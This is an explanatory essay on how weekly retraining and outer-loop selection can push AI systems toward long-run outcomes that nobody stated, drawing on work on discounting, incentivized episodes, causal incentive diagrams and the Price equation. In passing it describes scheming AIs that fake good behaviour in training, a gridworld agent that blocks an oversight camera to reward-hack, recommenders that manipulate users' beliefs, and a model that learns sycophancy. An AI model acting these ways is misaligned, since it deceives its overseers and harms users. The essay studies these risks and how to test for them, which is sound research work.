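# How repeated training and deployment can push AI systems toward long-run outcomes without a stated goal

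## What it means to optimize without a stated goal

Engineers train most AI systems on scores that arrive soon after the system acts, such as a user's rating of a reply, a click on a video, or whether a piece of code passes a test. They seldom state an objective for the next month or year. But a system in public use changes its users and the data they produce, and its developers keep updating it on that data. Over many rounds, this cycle might favour behaviour whose benefits come long after any single score. Chance or repeated short-term optimization might also produce changes that only look purposeful. Distinguishing these cases requires some machine learning vocabulary and a concept of optimization that doesn't assume anyone has a goal.

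### A chatbot that changes every week

Imagine a chatbot whose users rate its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Every Sunday the company adjusts the model to make replies like last week's popular ones more likely, and on Monday it releases the new version. Suppose the model often ends conversations by offering to pick the subject up next time. Users rate these endings no higher at the time than plain ones, but over three months, people who see the offer come back more often. Could the weekly updates make the offer more common because of this later effect?

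Suppose a model has a habit that keeps users around. A thumbs-up in April makes April's reply more likely, but the training calculation doesn't trace it back to a sentence from January that helped keep the user. Long-run outcomes can still shape the model's behavior in three indirect ways. First, users who stayed because of the habit supply more of April's ratings, and they may well like the habit. Second, the company may run two versions side by side for a quarter and keep whichever retains more users. Third, the model itself might predict what will happen in April and act on that prediction. These mechanisms are different, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

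The example is only slightly simpler than real practice. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. It also tests promising candidates on a small number of users to compare ratings and usage patterns. Cursor, which makes a code editor, releases new versions of its autocomplete model throughout the day and trains on which suggestions users accept. Cursor says most other providers release a named model every few months. Daily Dose of Data Science reports that Cursor can ship an improved version of its coding agent, Composer, as often as every five hours.

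### The vocabulary of training

A model is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. A loss is a number that measures how bad the model's output was. The gradient of the loss gives the slope for each parameter: which way to turn it, and how steeply the loss responds. A gradient update moves all the parameters a little way downhill. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, writes the step as

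s → s − η∇L

where s is the current setting of the parameters, ∇L the gradient of the loss and η the learning rate, a small number that fixes the size of the step.

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) finds the square root of 2 by using gradient descent to adjust one parameter, x, until it minimizes (x² − 2)². At the starting point x = 1, the slope 4x(x² − 2) is −4, so with a learning rate of 0.001 the first update moves x to 1.004. After about a thousand more updates, x settles at 1.41421.

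Reinforcement learning makes actions that led to high reward more probable. An episode is a stretch of actions whose rewards the training adds together, such as one game of chess, so a win can make an opening move from forty moves earlier more probable. Discounting reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where γ is between 0 and 1. If the chatbot's developers treated each week as a step and set γ to 0.9, a thumbs-up twelve weeks away would have a weight of 0.28. When γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts. Researchers call such training myopic, and the Sunday update is an example of it.

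Deployment means putting a model into use. Retraining means training on data that developers gathered after releasing an earlier version, then releasing the result. Sunday's updates are an inner loop because they change one model. The quarterly comparison is an outer loop, which selects between models, or between training settings, by their results. The two loops can run on different schedules and favour different things. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on nested loops, describes a slow outer loss, such as death or bankruptcy, that constrains a fast inner one. The outer loss gives few data points, but they are real outcomes. Training on the inner loss is faster but may teach the wrong thing, so a company could win the ratings every week and still lose its customers.

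### Design without a designer

Natural selection is the standard example of a process that produces well-adapted designs without a goal or foresight. Mutations occur regardless of what an organism will need, but organisms with helpful ones leave more offspring, and over many generations this has produced eyes.

Keeping partial successes can speed up a search more than one might expect. Arthur uses Richard Dawkins's old example of a combination lock with 23 lettered wheels and one correct phrase. Guessing whole combinations at one a second would take about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the search takes about ten minutes even when the wheels must be solved one at a time. By Arthur's formula, it takes about a minute and a half when all the wrong wheels spin together. Unlike evolution, the lock has a target, so the calculation shows only how much retention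 speeds up the search.

Arthur gives three conditions for this kind of cumulative selection, none of which mentions offspring or a population:

- the features of a system vary at random;
- some states last longer than others;
- how long a state lasts resembles how long its recent predecessors lasted.

A process that lacks the second condition only drifts, meaning it changes through chance or sampling, and one that lacks the third is random search. The weekly chatbot meets all three conditions, at least loosely, because its versions differ, some habits outlast others, and each version starts from the last one's weights. But the conditions don't specify which results determine what lasts, or how late those results can come.

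*Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) describes an experiment in which lineages of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* had to switch back and forth, by mutation, between a type that overproduces cellulose and a type that produces none. A lineage that failed to produce the required type in time died out, and a surviving lineage replaced it. In one of the four groups of lineages, a single gene acquired a repeated sequence that raised the gene's mutation rate about 10,000-fold, so cells could switch quickly between types. Extinctions fell from 26% to 10% per switch. The paper says the gene "appears to anticipate environmental change", but nothing in the cell looks ahead. The same demand kept recurring, and lineages that had acquired by chance a fast way to meet it were more likely to survive.

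Two of the other groups survived with mutation rates at least 300 times higher across the whole genome, and one suffered a mass extinction. The result also depended on selection at two levels, among cells and among lineages. The experimenters built in the second level, which in machine learning would be called an outer loop, by replacing failed lineages. Without these replacements, all four groups would have died out early.

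The usual objection to applying this to training is that mutations are random, whereas gradient updates move in a direction that reduces the loss. Arthur accepts this difference and compares it to selective breeding, but still counts gradient descent as cumulative selection. The mathematics supports Arthur on this point. In Lande's equation, Δz̄ = G∇ln W̄, the average trait z̄ climbs the slope of log mean fitness W̄ at a rate that depends on heritable variation G. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) calls this literally gradient ascent, finds a similar form in the Price equation, and cites work in which random mutation of a network's weights approximates noisy gradient descent.

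The comparison between training and natural selection is weaker on timing. Natural selection acts on anything that affects how many descendants an organism leaves, however late the effect occurs and even if no one wrote a formula for it. A gradient update responds only to the loss that engineers wrote, on the data they supplied, so delayed effects can shape training only through something like later data or an outer loop.

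### Three accounts of optimization

Whether the weekly cycle counts as optimization when no one has named an objective depends on how optimization is defined. Three writers on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early discussion of AI alignment took place, give definitions that lead to different answers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) treats optimization as hitting a small target. The target is the share of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that occurred, and the amount of optimization, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of one over that share. An outcome in the top millionth scores about 20 bits. If the company tries 1,024 random variants of its chatbot and keeps the one with the best ratings, about one random variant in 1,024 would do as well, so the result scores about 10 bits.

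The figure depends on the ranking. If the same variants are ranked by how many users remain after three months, and ratings have no bearing on that, the winner is effectively a random draw. It will probably rank near the middle, where the measure gives one bit. In an earlier post, *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky allows the ranking to be "implicit or explicit", so a process with no named objective can qualify. An observer then has to infer the ranking from behaviour, and a commenter on the post objected that almost any behaviour optimizes some ranking. Yudkowsky's answer is that an inferred ranking must predict enough to justify using it, which an observer can test by fitting it to part of the evidence and forecasting the rest. The ranking must also be consistent. If users prefer short replies to long ones, long ones to chatty ones, and chatty ones to short ones, the model could change every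 week for years without optimizing anything.

The measure also needs a baseline, which *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defines as a default distribution over outcomes. For the chatbot, a sensible default is the same series of updates with the ratings shuffled at random. Showing that ratings drove the model toward an outcome requires this comparison or a similar one.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a more radical doubt. It denies that goal-directedness can be measured objectively, and holds that a formal model can only fit the system it describes better or worse. This may be right about goals, but it is a weaker objection to the idea of optimization pressure, which is a process's systematic tendency to keep some behaviours and discard others according to their results, whether or not anyone intends it. One can test for this pressure by changing the results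 and observing which behaviours the process keeps.

Flint's account does not use the ranking. An optimizing system tends to move from a broad set of starting states, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target states, and continues to do so when disturbed. The square-root program qualifies because it still reaches √2 if x is overwritten halfway through, though its basin is smaller than Flint claims. From −1 the code finds −√2, at zero it stops, and from a start above about 22 its steps overshoot and the estimate diverges. A tree also qualifies because it regrows after losing a branch, though no single part of it does the optimizing. A satellite does not, because it stays in its new orbit after a nudge.

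On this view, an observer infers a system's target from where the system goes, so the system doesn't need a stated objective. Engineers could test this by treating the chatbot, its users and its weekly updates as one system, deliberately training the habit of offering to continue out of the model, and seeing whether it returns. If the habit climbs back from several different starting levels, the system optimizes for it in Flint's sense. If it stays where the engineers put it, like the satellite, the earlier rise looks more like drift. A return would not show that the three-month effect was responsible, though, since something in the weekly ratings could also bring the habit back.

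The definition is broad enough that a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley counts as a weak optimizing system. Heylighen's similar definition of goal-directedness, discussed in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), excludes such cases by covering only systems far from equilibrium. A review attached to Flint's essay objects that the definition leaves out learning: an agent can steer many kinds of environment without knowing beforehand which one it is in, but runaway global warming, which would also count as an optimizing system, cannot. In the chatbot example, the company, users and model could together form an optimizing system while the model by itself pursues nothing.

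Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) divides optimization into selection and control. A selection process generates options, scores them and tries again, and only the final choice matters. Picking one chatbot out of 1,024 is a clear case. A controller has only one path through the world, and each step can change which options come next and how good they are. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, but thermostats and plants are also controllers, and a plant contains no explicit target. Textbook selection uses an explicit score, while an observer may have to infer one for a controller.

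Each Sunday's update to the chatbot looks like selection based on a fixed set of ratings. Over a year, the process looks more like control, because each release can change who rates the next one and what they expect, and only one history actually happens. That makes the long-run claim hard to test, since there are no rejected histories to count. Demski admits to some remaining confusion about the distinction between selection and control. Natural selection counts as selection in Demski's terms but runs live, like a controller, and the two labels may describe ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system, a reading that fits the chatbot well.

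### Four things called a horizon

Writers use "long-horizon" for at least four different quantities, and it is easy to show one and conclude another.

| Term | What it measures | In the weekly chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Stated horizon | The stretch of future reward or loss that the written training objective counts | One reply and its rating |
| Optimization horizon | The longest delay over which an action's consequences can still affect which behaviour training or deployment keeps | At least a week; three months if the company picks versions by quarterly retention |
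| Planning horizon | How far ahead the trained system itself looks when it chooses an action | Perhaps the end of the conversation, perhaps only the end of the sentence |
| Task length | How long a job the model can complete, usually in the time a skilled person would need | Anything from a quick question to a day of programming |

Joe Carlsmith's "incentivized episode" is narrower than the optimization horizon because it covers only the consequences that training directly pressures a model to optimize for.

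The four can differ widely in a single system. The bacteria had a planning horizon of zero, yet a mutation's effect on later switches helped determine which lineages survived. A model that drafts a ten-year business plan and is rated the same afternoon may plan years ahead, even though its training uses only that afternoon's rating. Bad behaviour in a deployed chatbot is not evidence of a long optimization horizon either. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback in the GPT-4o update and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

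Task length and feedback delay tend to grow together. Composer now gets user feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Cursor expects agents on longer jobs to return to the user every few hours or less often. That would lengthen the gap between an action and its score to hours. Even then, next quarter's retention has no influence unless someone uses it to choose between versions or its effects show up in later training data.

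## How to tell how far ahead a training process reaches

Engineers choose the stated horizon, usually by setting the discount factor γ, so it is the easiest horizon to look up. But it is a poor guide to the optimization horizon, which depends on how later events affect the updates.

### What the discount factor settles

Researchers call the discounted sum of later rewards the return. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the return at step t is

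Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

If every reward is 1, the discounted sum of rewards equals 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Engineers use this as a rule of thumb for how many steps ahead rewards still matter to the objective. It gives about 10 steps when γ is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999.

With γ at 0.99, rewards more than 100 steps away still hold 37% of the total weight, so step 100 is not a sharp cutoff. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* gives a second measure, ln 2/ln(1/γ), which is the number of steps that hold the first half of the weight. For the same γ, that is 69 steps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lets the user choose what fraction of the weight to ignore, and ignoring the last 1% gives 459 steps, again for the same γ.

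Raising γ can change which action is best, and raising it further can change it back. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has an example in which an agent at a fork can go right and receive 0, then 50, then −50, for a return of 50γ − 50γ². If going left gives a reward of 5 immediately, the agent goes left when γ is below about 0.11, because the 50 is heavily discounted. Between about 0.11 and 0.89 it goes right. Above that it goes left again, because the loss now counts almost as much as the gain.

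The discount factor γ doesn't determine how far ahead the whole process reaches. A γ of 0.99 covers about 100 steps, which is nearly two years if a step of the chatbot's training is a week, but a heavy user might get through that many in a few days if a step is a single reply. Rewards that fall after the end of an episode don't count toward the return, however high γ is. The company's quarterly comparison between versions doesn't use γ. Even with γ at 0, an update still uses April's ratings, which come from whichever users stayed after January.

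The discount factor γ also doesn't fix how far ahead an agent plans, although *POMRL* (2022) calls 1/(1 − γ) the "effective planning horizon". *POMRL* studies agents that plan with an imperfect model of their world. These agents often perform better when they plan with a lower γ than the one used to evaluate them, and the best γ for planning rises as they gather more data. A single agent can therefore have one discount factor for planning and another for evaluation.

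*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that even a plain horizon of H steps is ambiguous. In its example, staying put gives a reward of 1 per step, while leaving gives a larger reward once and then nothing. If H is the length of an episode, the best policy stays until the last step and then leaves. If H is how far the agent looks ahead each time it chooses, and H is more than 1, the agent never leaves, because the last step in its horizon moves one step later with each choice.

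### Two kinds of episode

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether AI systems might fake good behaviour in training to gain power later. It defines the incentivized episode as the span of time after an action that training "actively punishes the model for not optimizing". A training run from January 1 to July 1 can have an incentivized episode of six months at most, because no gradient in that run could depend on anything that happens after July 1. For an action taken on June 1, the limit is one month. The true span may be much shorter than these limits.

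Updates to the weekly chatbot have no set end date like July 1, so any limit on how far ahead its training reaches has to come from how each update gets its data.

Carlsmith contrasts this with the intuitive episode, which is the unit designers would naturally call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation. Choosing a unit doesn't stop training from optimizing for what happens after it. Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, so someone might call each prediction an episode. But Carlsmith notes that in a transformer, the network design behind most language models, training also shapes the computation at one token to help predict later ones.

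In a simple game, an agent each day either takes +1 for itself or gives +10 to the next day's agent, and the designers call each day an episode. An agent that always gives receives 10 a day from the second day on, while an agent that always takes receives 1. Yet on any single day, taking earns 1 more than giving: 11 instead of 10 if the previous day's agent gave, and 1 instead of 0 if it didn't. If training directly pressures the agent to give, the incentivized episode is longer than the designers' one-day episode.

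Whether training produces givers or takers depends on the algorithm. Carlsmith expects plain policy gradients, which make actions more probable according to the reward that followed them, to produce takers. He is not certain, because an unexpected reward of 10 at the start of a day might reinforce whatever the agent does that day, including giving.

In the plain version of the method, this effect cancels out on average. The agent draws its choice independently each day, so the inherited 10 reinforces giving and taking in proportion to how often the agent already chooses them. Only the extra 1 for taking shifts the policy. If the developers credited each choice with two days of reward, giving would score much higher than taking. Other algorithms are less predictable. In simulations by Krueger and colleagues (2020), an algorithm that ignores future reward sometimes learned to give.

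Outer loops can also extend the reach of training. In Carlsmith's example, 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, learning as they go, and the developers keep the one that does best in the last game. If losing early games helped an agent win the last one, this selection would favour losing early, even though no update rewarded it. Carlsmith expects outer loops to be much weaker than gradient descent in many cases. That is plausible here, since choosing one agent from 1,000 provides only about ten bits of selection for the whole run. But a weak pressure can still matter when nothing opposes it, as with the chatbot's offer to continue, which does not lower its ratings.

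### When the reward is a forecast

Carlsmith counts a later consequence as part of the incentivized episode only if it actually happens and then affects the gradients. For example, a model acts at time 1, the action yields gold coins at time 5, and the update at time 6 depends on how many. The hard case is an overseer who predicts at time 2 how many coins the action will yield and updates the model at time 3. If the prediction is perfect, the gradients are the same as if the overseer had waited. Carlsmith still excludes predicted consequences from the incentivized episode, but notes that using such predictions could be a way to train models on short episodes to work toward distant results.

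Leaving actual outcomes out of the reward makes a difference because overseers make forecasting mistakes. A strategy is rewarded for looking promising to the overseer, whether or not it works, so one that succeeds in a way the overseer didn't foresee gets no reward. If the overseer could forecast perfectly, leaving outcomes out would seem arbitrary.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method on this difference. The training is myopic, with a horizon of one step. At each step, the model maximizes its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Any foresight the training rewards comes from the overseer, so the model gains nothing from a long plan whose steps the overseer wouldn't think useful. It can still gain by making a single action look better than it is.

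The method works only if real outcomes stay out of the approval score. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model finish the task after each action and used the result as the score. The model again learned multi-step reward hacking, which means scoring well through a combination of steps its designers wouldn't want.

Outcomes could also affect training more slowly. Suppose the chatbot's raters learn from the company's retention figures that offers to continue the conversation keep users, and begin to rate such offers higher. The results of January's replies then influence April's updates through the raters' changed ratings. A forecast keeps the optimization horizon short only if the forecaster isn't learning from the results of the model's own actions.

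### Can short episodes favour long-term goals?

Carlsmith claims we can know "by definition" that training isn't directly pressuring the model to care about anything beyond the incentivized episode. A reader objected in a comment under the text that no definition can establish this. We can know which events drive the updates, but not which goals the updates will favour.

The reader imagines developers who have very good tools for inspecting a model's internal workings and use them to reward, today, patterns that amount to caring about what happens after today. Everything that causes the update happens within the episode, yet the training pushes toward a longer-term goal. In less contrived cases, a correlation is enough. If models with some long-term goal tend to score better within the episode, training will favour that goal, much as keeping x small also keeps x² small. The reader suggests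 the name "incentivizing episode" and would treat all of training as one.

The objection succeeds against the "by definition" claim, and Carlsmith comes close to conceding it by accepting as possible a case that the definition would rule out. Carlsmith allows that the goal "maximize gold coins over all time" might earn more coins in ten minutes than a goal limited to those ten minutes, perhaps because the simpler goal frees up capacity for collecting them. Carlsmith writes that in this case it is more natural to say that training directly pressures the model toward the longer-term goal.

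An outcome can still shape training only if it affects the updates. Suppose the chatbot's raters like replies that show concern for the user's life a year from now. The weekly updates will favour such replies. If the advice in them harmed people a year later, and neither the raters nor the company learned of it, the updates would be the same. Training would have favoured replies that seem concerned with the long run, but the advice's long-run results would not have affected which replies it favoured.

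How far ahead a training process reaches depends on how late a result can come and still affect an update. Treating the whole of training as a single episode would often overstate that reach. If a six-month run consists of separate ten-minute games, and each update depends only on the score of the current game, the training may reach no further than ten minutes. Whether training on short episodes produces models with long-term aims is a separate question.

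### Tracing the path from actions to rewards

One way to locate the boundary is to draw a causal graph. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) proposed reading an agent's incentives from such a graph. Some nodes stand for the agent's decisions, some for its utility (the reward it maximizes) and the rest for other facts about the world. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another.

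In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) added a precise test for whether an agent has reason to influence a variable X. They call such a reason an instrumental control incentive. An agent has one if its effect on X, apart from everything else it does, would change its expected utility. They proved that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility.

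The main example is a recommender system that chooses posts to get clicks. Posts affect the user's later opinions, and those opinions affect clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change opinions. For instance, it might show posts that stir strong emotions because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but the system has no incentive to change them because the posts can't affect them.

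The designers could remove the incentive by rewarding the system for predicted clicks, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The choice of posts would still affect the reward, but changing the user's mind wouldn't. The model would have to keep estimating what the original user would click. If engineers retrained it every week on users whom the recommender had already changed, changing users' opinions would affect the reward again. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) applies the same reasoning to "delicate" parts of the world, which designers don't want an agent to steer. If there is no path from such a part to the reward, the agent has no incentive to control that part, although it may still affect it by accident.

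Farquhar and colleagues use these diagrams to compare their method with ordinary reinforcement learning. They prove that an ordinary agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward in the episode, while an agent trained with their method has one only over the current state, reward and approval.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams require knowledge of what causes what, don't show how strong an incentive is, and are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time. Retraining adds a further difficulty. January's reward doesn't depend on anything in April, so a diagram of January's decision alone will show no incentive to keep users. The diagram has to include the later updates to capture the chatbot's long-run behaviour.

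Even when a long-run outcome can affect training, training doesn't necessarily favour that outcome. For example, training on returning users' ratings favours habits that keep the users who like them. If a habit kept users who disliked it, their low ratings would make it less common, even though it improved retention.

### How the horizon changes the incentive to influence users

Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition of incentive. They compare how a person's preferences develop under the system's best policy with how they would develop if the system did nothing. If every optimal policy changes that development, the objective creates an incentive for influence, even if the change is a side effect. An agent rewarded only for acting randomly could qualify if its random behaviour changed people. This definition covers harms that the path test misses, but it is too broad for identifying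 long-run pressure because a side effect may never feed back into training.

Their model lets a person's judgments change along with the person. In one example, Bob doesn't believe in conspiracy theories and gives the system 10 points for every step on which it leaves him alone. If it shows him conspiracy content, he gives that step −100 but becomes a believer, and then gives 100 points for each further helping. The totals depend on how many steps the system counts:

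| Steps counted | Leaving Bob alone | Showing conspiracy content every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |

With a horizon of three or more steps, a system that maximizes Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't change back. If the changed person gives a higher average reward in the long run than the unchanged person ever could, influence is optimal over a long enough horizon, because the extra reward eventually outweighs any one-off loss from changing the person. Relearning Bob's preferences at intervals might not help, because the converted Bob would say he wants more of the same.

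Short horizons can encourage clickbait. A misleading headline earns a click now but disillusions the user later, so a system that counts only one step will choose it, while one that counts more steps may not. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But longer horizons could also let a recommender discover ways to make users addicted, whose rewards take longer to arrive.

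Influence can also be the better choice only at intermediate horizons. In another example from the same paper, doing nothing earns 1 point a step, while influencing the person loses 10 points on each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence earns more in total only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. In a further example, the better choice alternates between odd and even horizons.

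The numbers are invented, and Carroll and colleagues use the examples to prove that such cases can exist, without estimating how common they are. The examples show that neither shortening nor lengthening the horizon is guaranteed to remove the incentive to influence users.

### Three tests for long-run pressure

To show that long-run results are shaping a system, an experiment has to rule out simpler explanations. The behaviour may have drifted upward by chance. It may be correlated with something else that scores well now and spread along with it. Or it may score well now itself, in which case ordinary short-term optimization explains it. Three questions help to separate these possibilities:

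- Does the system give up present score for later score?
- Does the behaviour vanish when experimenters cut the path from later consequences to the updates?
- Does it grow when selection spans a longer interval?

| Explanation | Present score | Path cut | Longer interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | May fall, but not consistently across repeated runs | No systematic change | No consistent direction |
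| Correlation | The behaviour may cost something, but what comes with it pays now | Behaviour remains | No growth |
| Short-term optimization | No sacrifice, except by mistake | Behaviour remains | No growth |
| Long-run pressure | May fall if the later gain is large enough | Behaviour fades or never develops | Growth once the interval covers the later gain, possibly followed by decline |

The chatbot's offer to continue isn't a clear test of sacrifice, because users rate it no lower than a plain ending. Engineers could make it a clearer test by subtracting a little from the score of every reply that contains it. If the offer still spread in several independent runs, drift and ordinary short-term optimization would become unlikely explanations. Correlation would be harder to exclude, since the offer might come with a warmer tone that users like at once. Finding no sacrifice wouldn't rule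 out a long reach either, because a quarterly comparison can favour a habit that doesn't lower immediate scores.

Cutting the path is the most informative test and the hardest to do cleanly. Engineers could take April's ratings only from new users, whom January's replies never affected. But new users may have different tastes, which would also change the short-term reward. A better test would run a second chatbot with frozen behaviour and take the ratings from its returning users. They would also be experienced, but the habits of the chatbot in training would not have influenced whether they stayed. The match would still be imperfect because they would be used to a different chatbot.

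The influence of the quarterly comparison needs to be cut separately, for example by choosing the winning version by lottery. Both cuts should start at the beginning of training, because removing a pressure doesn't necessarily remove a habit the model has already learned.

The company could test the interval by choosing between versions based on retention after one week, one month or three months. It would need to keep the number of versions, updates and selection rounds the same, because extra training could otherwise be mistaken for a longer reach. If the offer takes three months to bring people back, selection on one-week retention should do little to favor it. Carroll and colleagues show that influence can be worthwhile at some horizons but not at longer ones, so experimenters should write down the pattern they expect before they see the results. Otherwise they could interpret a rise,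 a fall, or a rise followed by a fall as confirmation.

In a gridworld experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent earns 1 point for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the designers expect the agent to push in only one. But if the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both in, spending extra steps now to earn a second point later. With a horizon of one step and an accurate approval score, the agent did what the designers intended. As the experimenters lengthened the horizon, the agent became more likely to block the camera.

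The horizon in that experiment was a setting in the algorithm, so the experimenters could cut or lengthen the path by changing one number. The chatbot's path runs through users, their ratings and the company's choice of versions, and an experimenter would have to interrupt each separately.

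## How repeated updates build up traits the reward never mentions

The weekly chatbot's replies may grow longer, warmer or quicker to agree, although nobody rates those traits and the Sunday update uses only thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Animal breeders face a similar problem when they select for one feature and get others with it. Biologists have had a formula for such changes, the Price equation, since 1970. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive the same formula for a model in training and use it to track traits that the reward doesn't target.

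### Deriving the Price equation

A trait is any measurable property of a model's outputs or internal activity. Let s be the trait's score for one output. For the chatbot, s could be 1 if a reply offers to return to the subject next time and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level T is the average of s over all the outputs the model might produce, weighted by their probability.

An update changes those probabilities. Soubki and colleagues define ω as an output's probability after the update divided by its probability before, so an output with an ω of 1.1 has become 10% more likely. Probabilities add up to 1 before and after the update, so if some outputs become more likely, others must become less likely. The average of ω, weighted by the old probabilities, is therefore exactly 1, as long as the update doesn't make any previously impossible output possible.

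Write E[ ] for an average under the old probabilities. Weighting each output by ω turns an old average into a new one, so the new trait level is E[ω(s + Δs)], where Δs is any change in the output's own score. Subtracting the old level gives

ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] + E[ωΔs]

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Because ω averages 1, the first two terms are the covariance of ω and s, and the result is the Price equation:

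ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

The first term, selection, is positive when outputs with the trait tend to gain probability. The second, transmission, covers changes in the scores themselves. Transmission is zero for a trait that a reader could find in the text, because a flattering reply is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

Internal traits are different because the same sentence can trigger different activity inside the model after an update. If an update raised every output's score by 0.02, the transmission term would be 0.02 even if no output had become more or less likely. Soubki and colleagues warn that this term is hard to interpret in language models. An update may change how the model represents a concept, so the old measurement no longer detects it.

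### From 50% to 88% in ten updates

Suppose half of the chatbot's replies contain the offer to continue, and one update multiplies the probability of each of those replies by 1.1 and of every other reply by 0.9. Then E[ωs] is 0.5 × 1.1, or 0.55. Subtracting the old share of 0.5 leaves a covariance of 0.05, so the share of replies with the offer rises from 50% to 55%.

For a trait that is either present or absent, the covariance equals the gap between the two values of ω, times the share of outputs with the trait, times the share without it. Here that is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5. If none or all of the outputs have the trait, the covariance is zero and selection can't change how common the trait is.

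The next update can keep the same ratio, 11 to 9, but it needs smaller factors of about 1.089 and 0.891. With 55% of replies now in the favoured group, reusing 1.1 and 0.9 would push the average of ω above 1. After this update, the offer appears in 60% of replies. Each update at this ratio multiplies the odds of the trait by 11/9.

| Updates | Trait starts at 50% | Trait starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
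| 1 | 55% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 88% | 7% |
| 20 | 98% | 36% |
| 30 | 99.8% | 81% |

A rare trait looks negligible for many updates. If it starts in 1% of outputs, it takes 23 updates to reach half of them, and the first five raise it by less than two percentage points. This calculation is based on a steady ratio, but in real training the ratio changes as the model does, and the trait's advantage may disappear or reverse.

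### How the reward gets into the equation

The reward doesn't appear in the Price equation, which holds for any update, including a random one. The reward can affect the trait only through ω or, for internal traits, Δs.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the connection for reinforcement learning on whole outputs. If π is the probability of one output and η the learning rate, the change in probability from one update is

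Δπ = ηπf + ξ

where ξ is noise from the particular batch of outputs that the model happened to produce. Dividing by π gives an ω of 1 + ηf + ξ/π. The quantity f acts like fitness in biology, and equations of this form, in which a type grows in proportion to its present share and its fitness, are called replicator dynamics.

An output's f combines its own reward with the rewards of other outputs, including outputs for other prompts. Each of those other rewards is multiplied by a factor that depends on how the two outputs are linked. A reply can therefore become more likely because training rewarded a different reply.

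### Traits that come along with the reward

Starting in 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats. Soubki and colleagues use the term "trait hitchhiking" for the equivalent in AI training. A trait hitchhikes if shifts in probability make it more or less common over a training run, even though the reward function doesn't explicitly target it.

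They show the effect first in a small simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Every answer has a hidden quality, which alone determines how likely it is to earn a reward. They also give some answers a trait that, depending on the run, tends to go with high quality, low quality or neither. Training uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method in which the model answers each prompt several times and the answers that beat the group's average become more likely. Over 2,000 updates, the trait spreads when it goes with high quality and declines when it goes with low quality, although the reward is the same in every run.

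The Price equation matched the trait's path in this simulation exactly, but the match was guaranteed because every probability was known and every score was fixed. The informative result is that correlation with quality was enough by itself to change the trait.

A language model has too many possible outputs to list, so the terms have to come from samples. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with about half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice sums such as (36 + 22) × 6. Except in a control group, each question came with a hint from a user, such as "Another person suggested D." The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of the hint. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers to each question.

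The experimenters measured sycophancy on 512 other questions, all with wrong hints. They compared how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it with how often it chose that answer when the hint suggested a different wrong one. The measure is 0 if hints have no influence and 1 if the model always copies them.

Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. When the hints were right only 10% or 25% of the time, or when there were no hints in training, a wrong hint still had near-zero influence at the end. The Price estimate of the total change, averaged over the three runs, was within 0.033 of the direct measurement in every condition.

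The dividing line makes sense because, with four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, while copying a hint that is right 50% of the time doubles the score of a model that can't do the sum. The model also had at most 16 tokens for its answer, which left little room to work it out. Copying wrong hints never earned any reward, but it came from a general habit of copying hints, which did earn reward.

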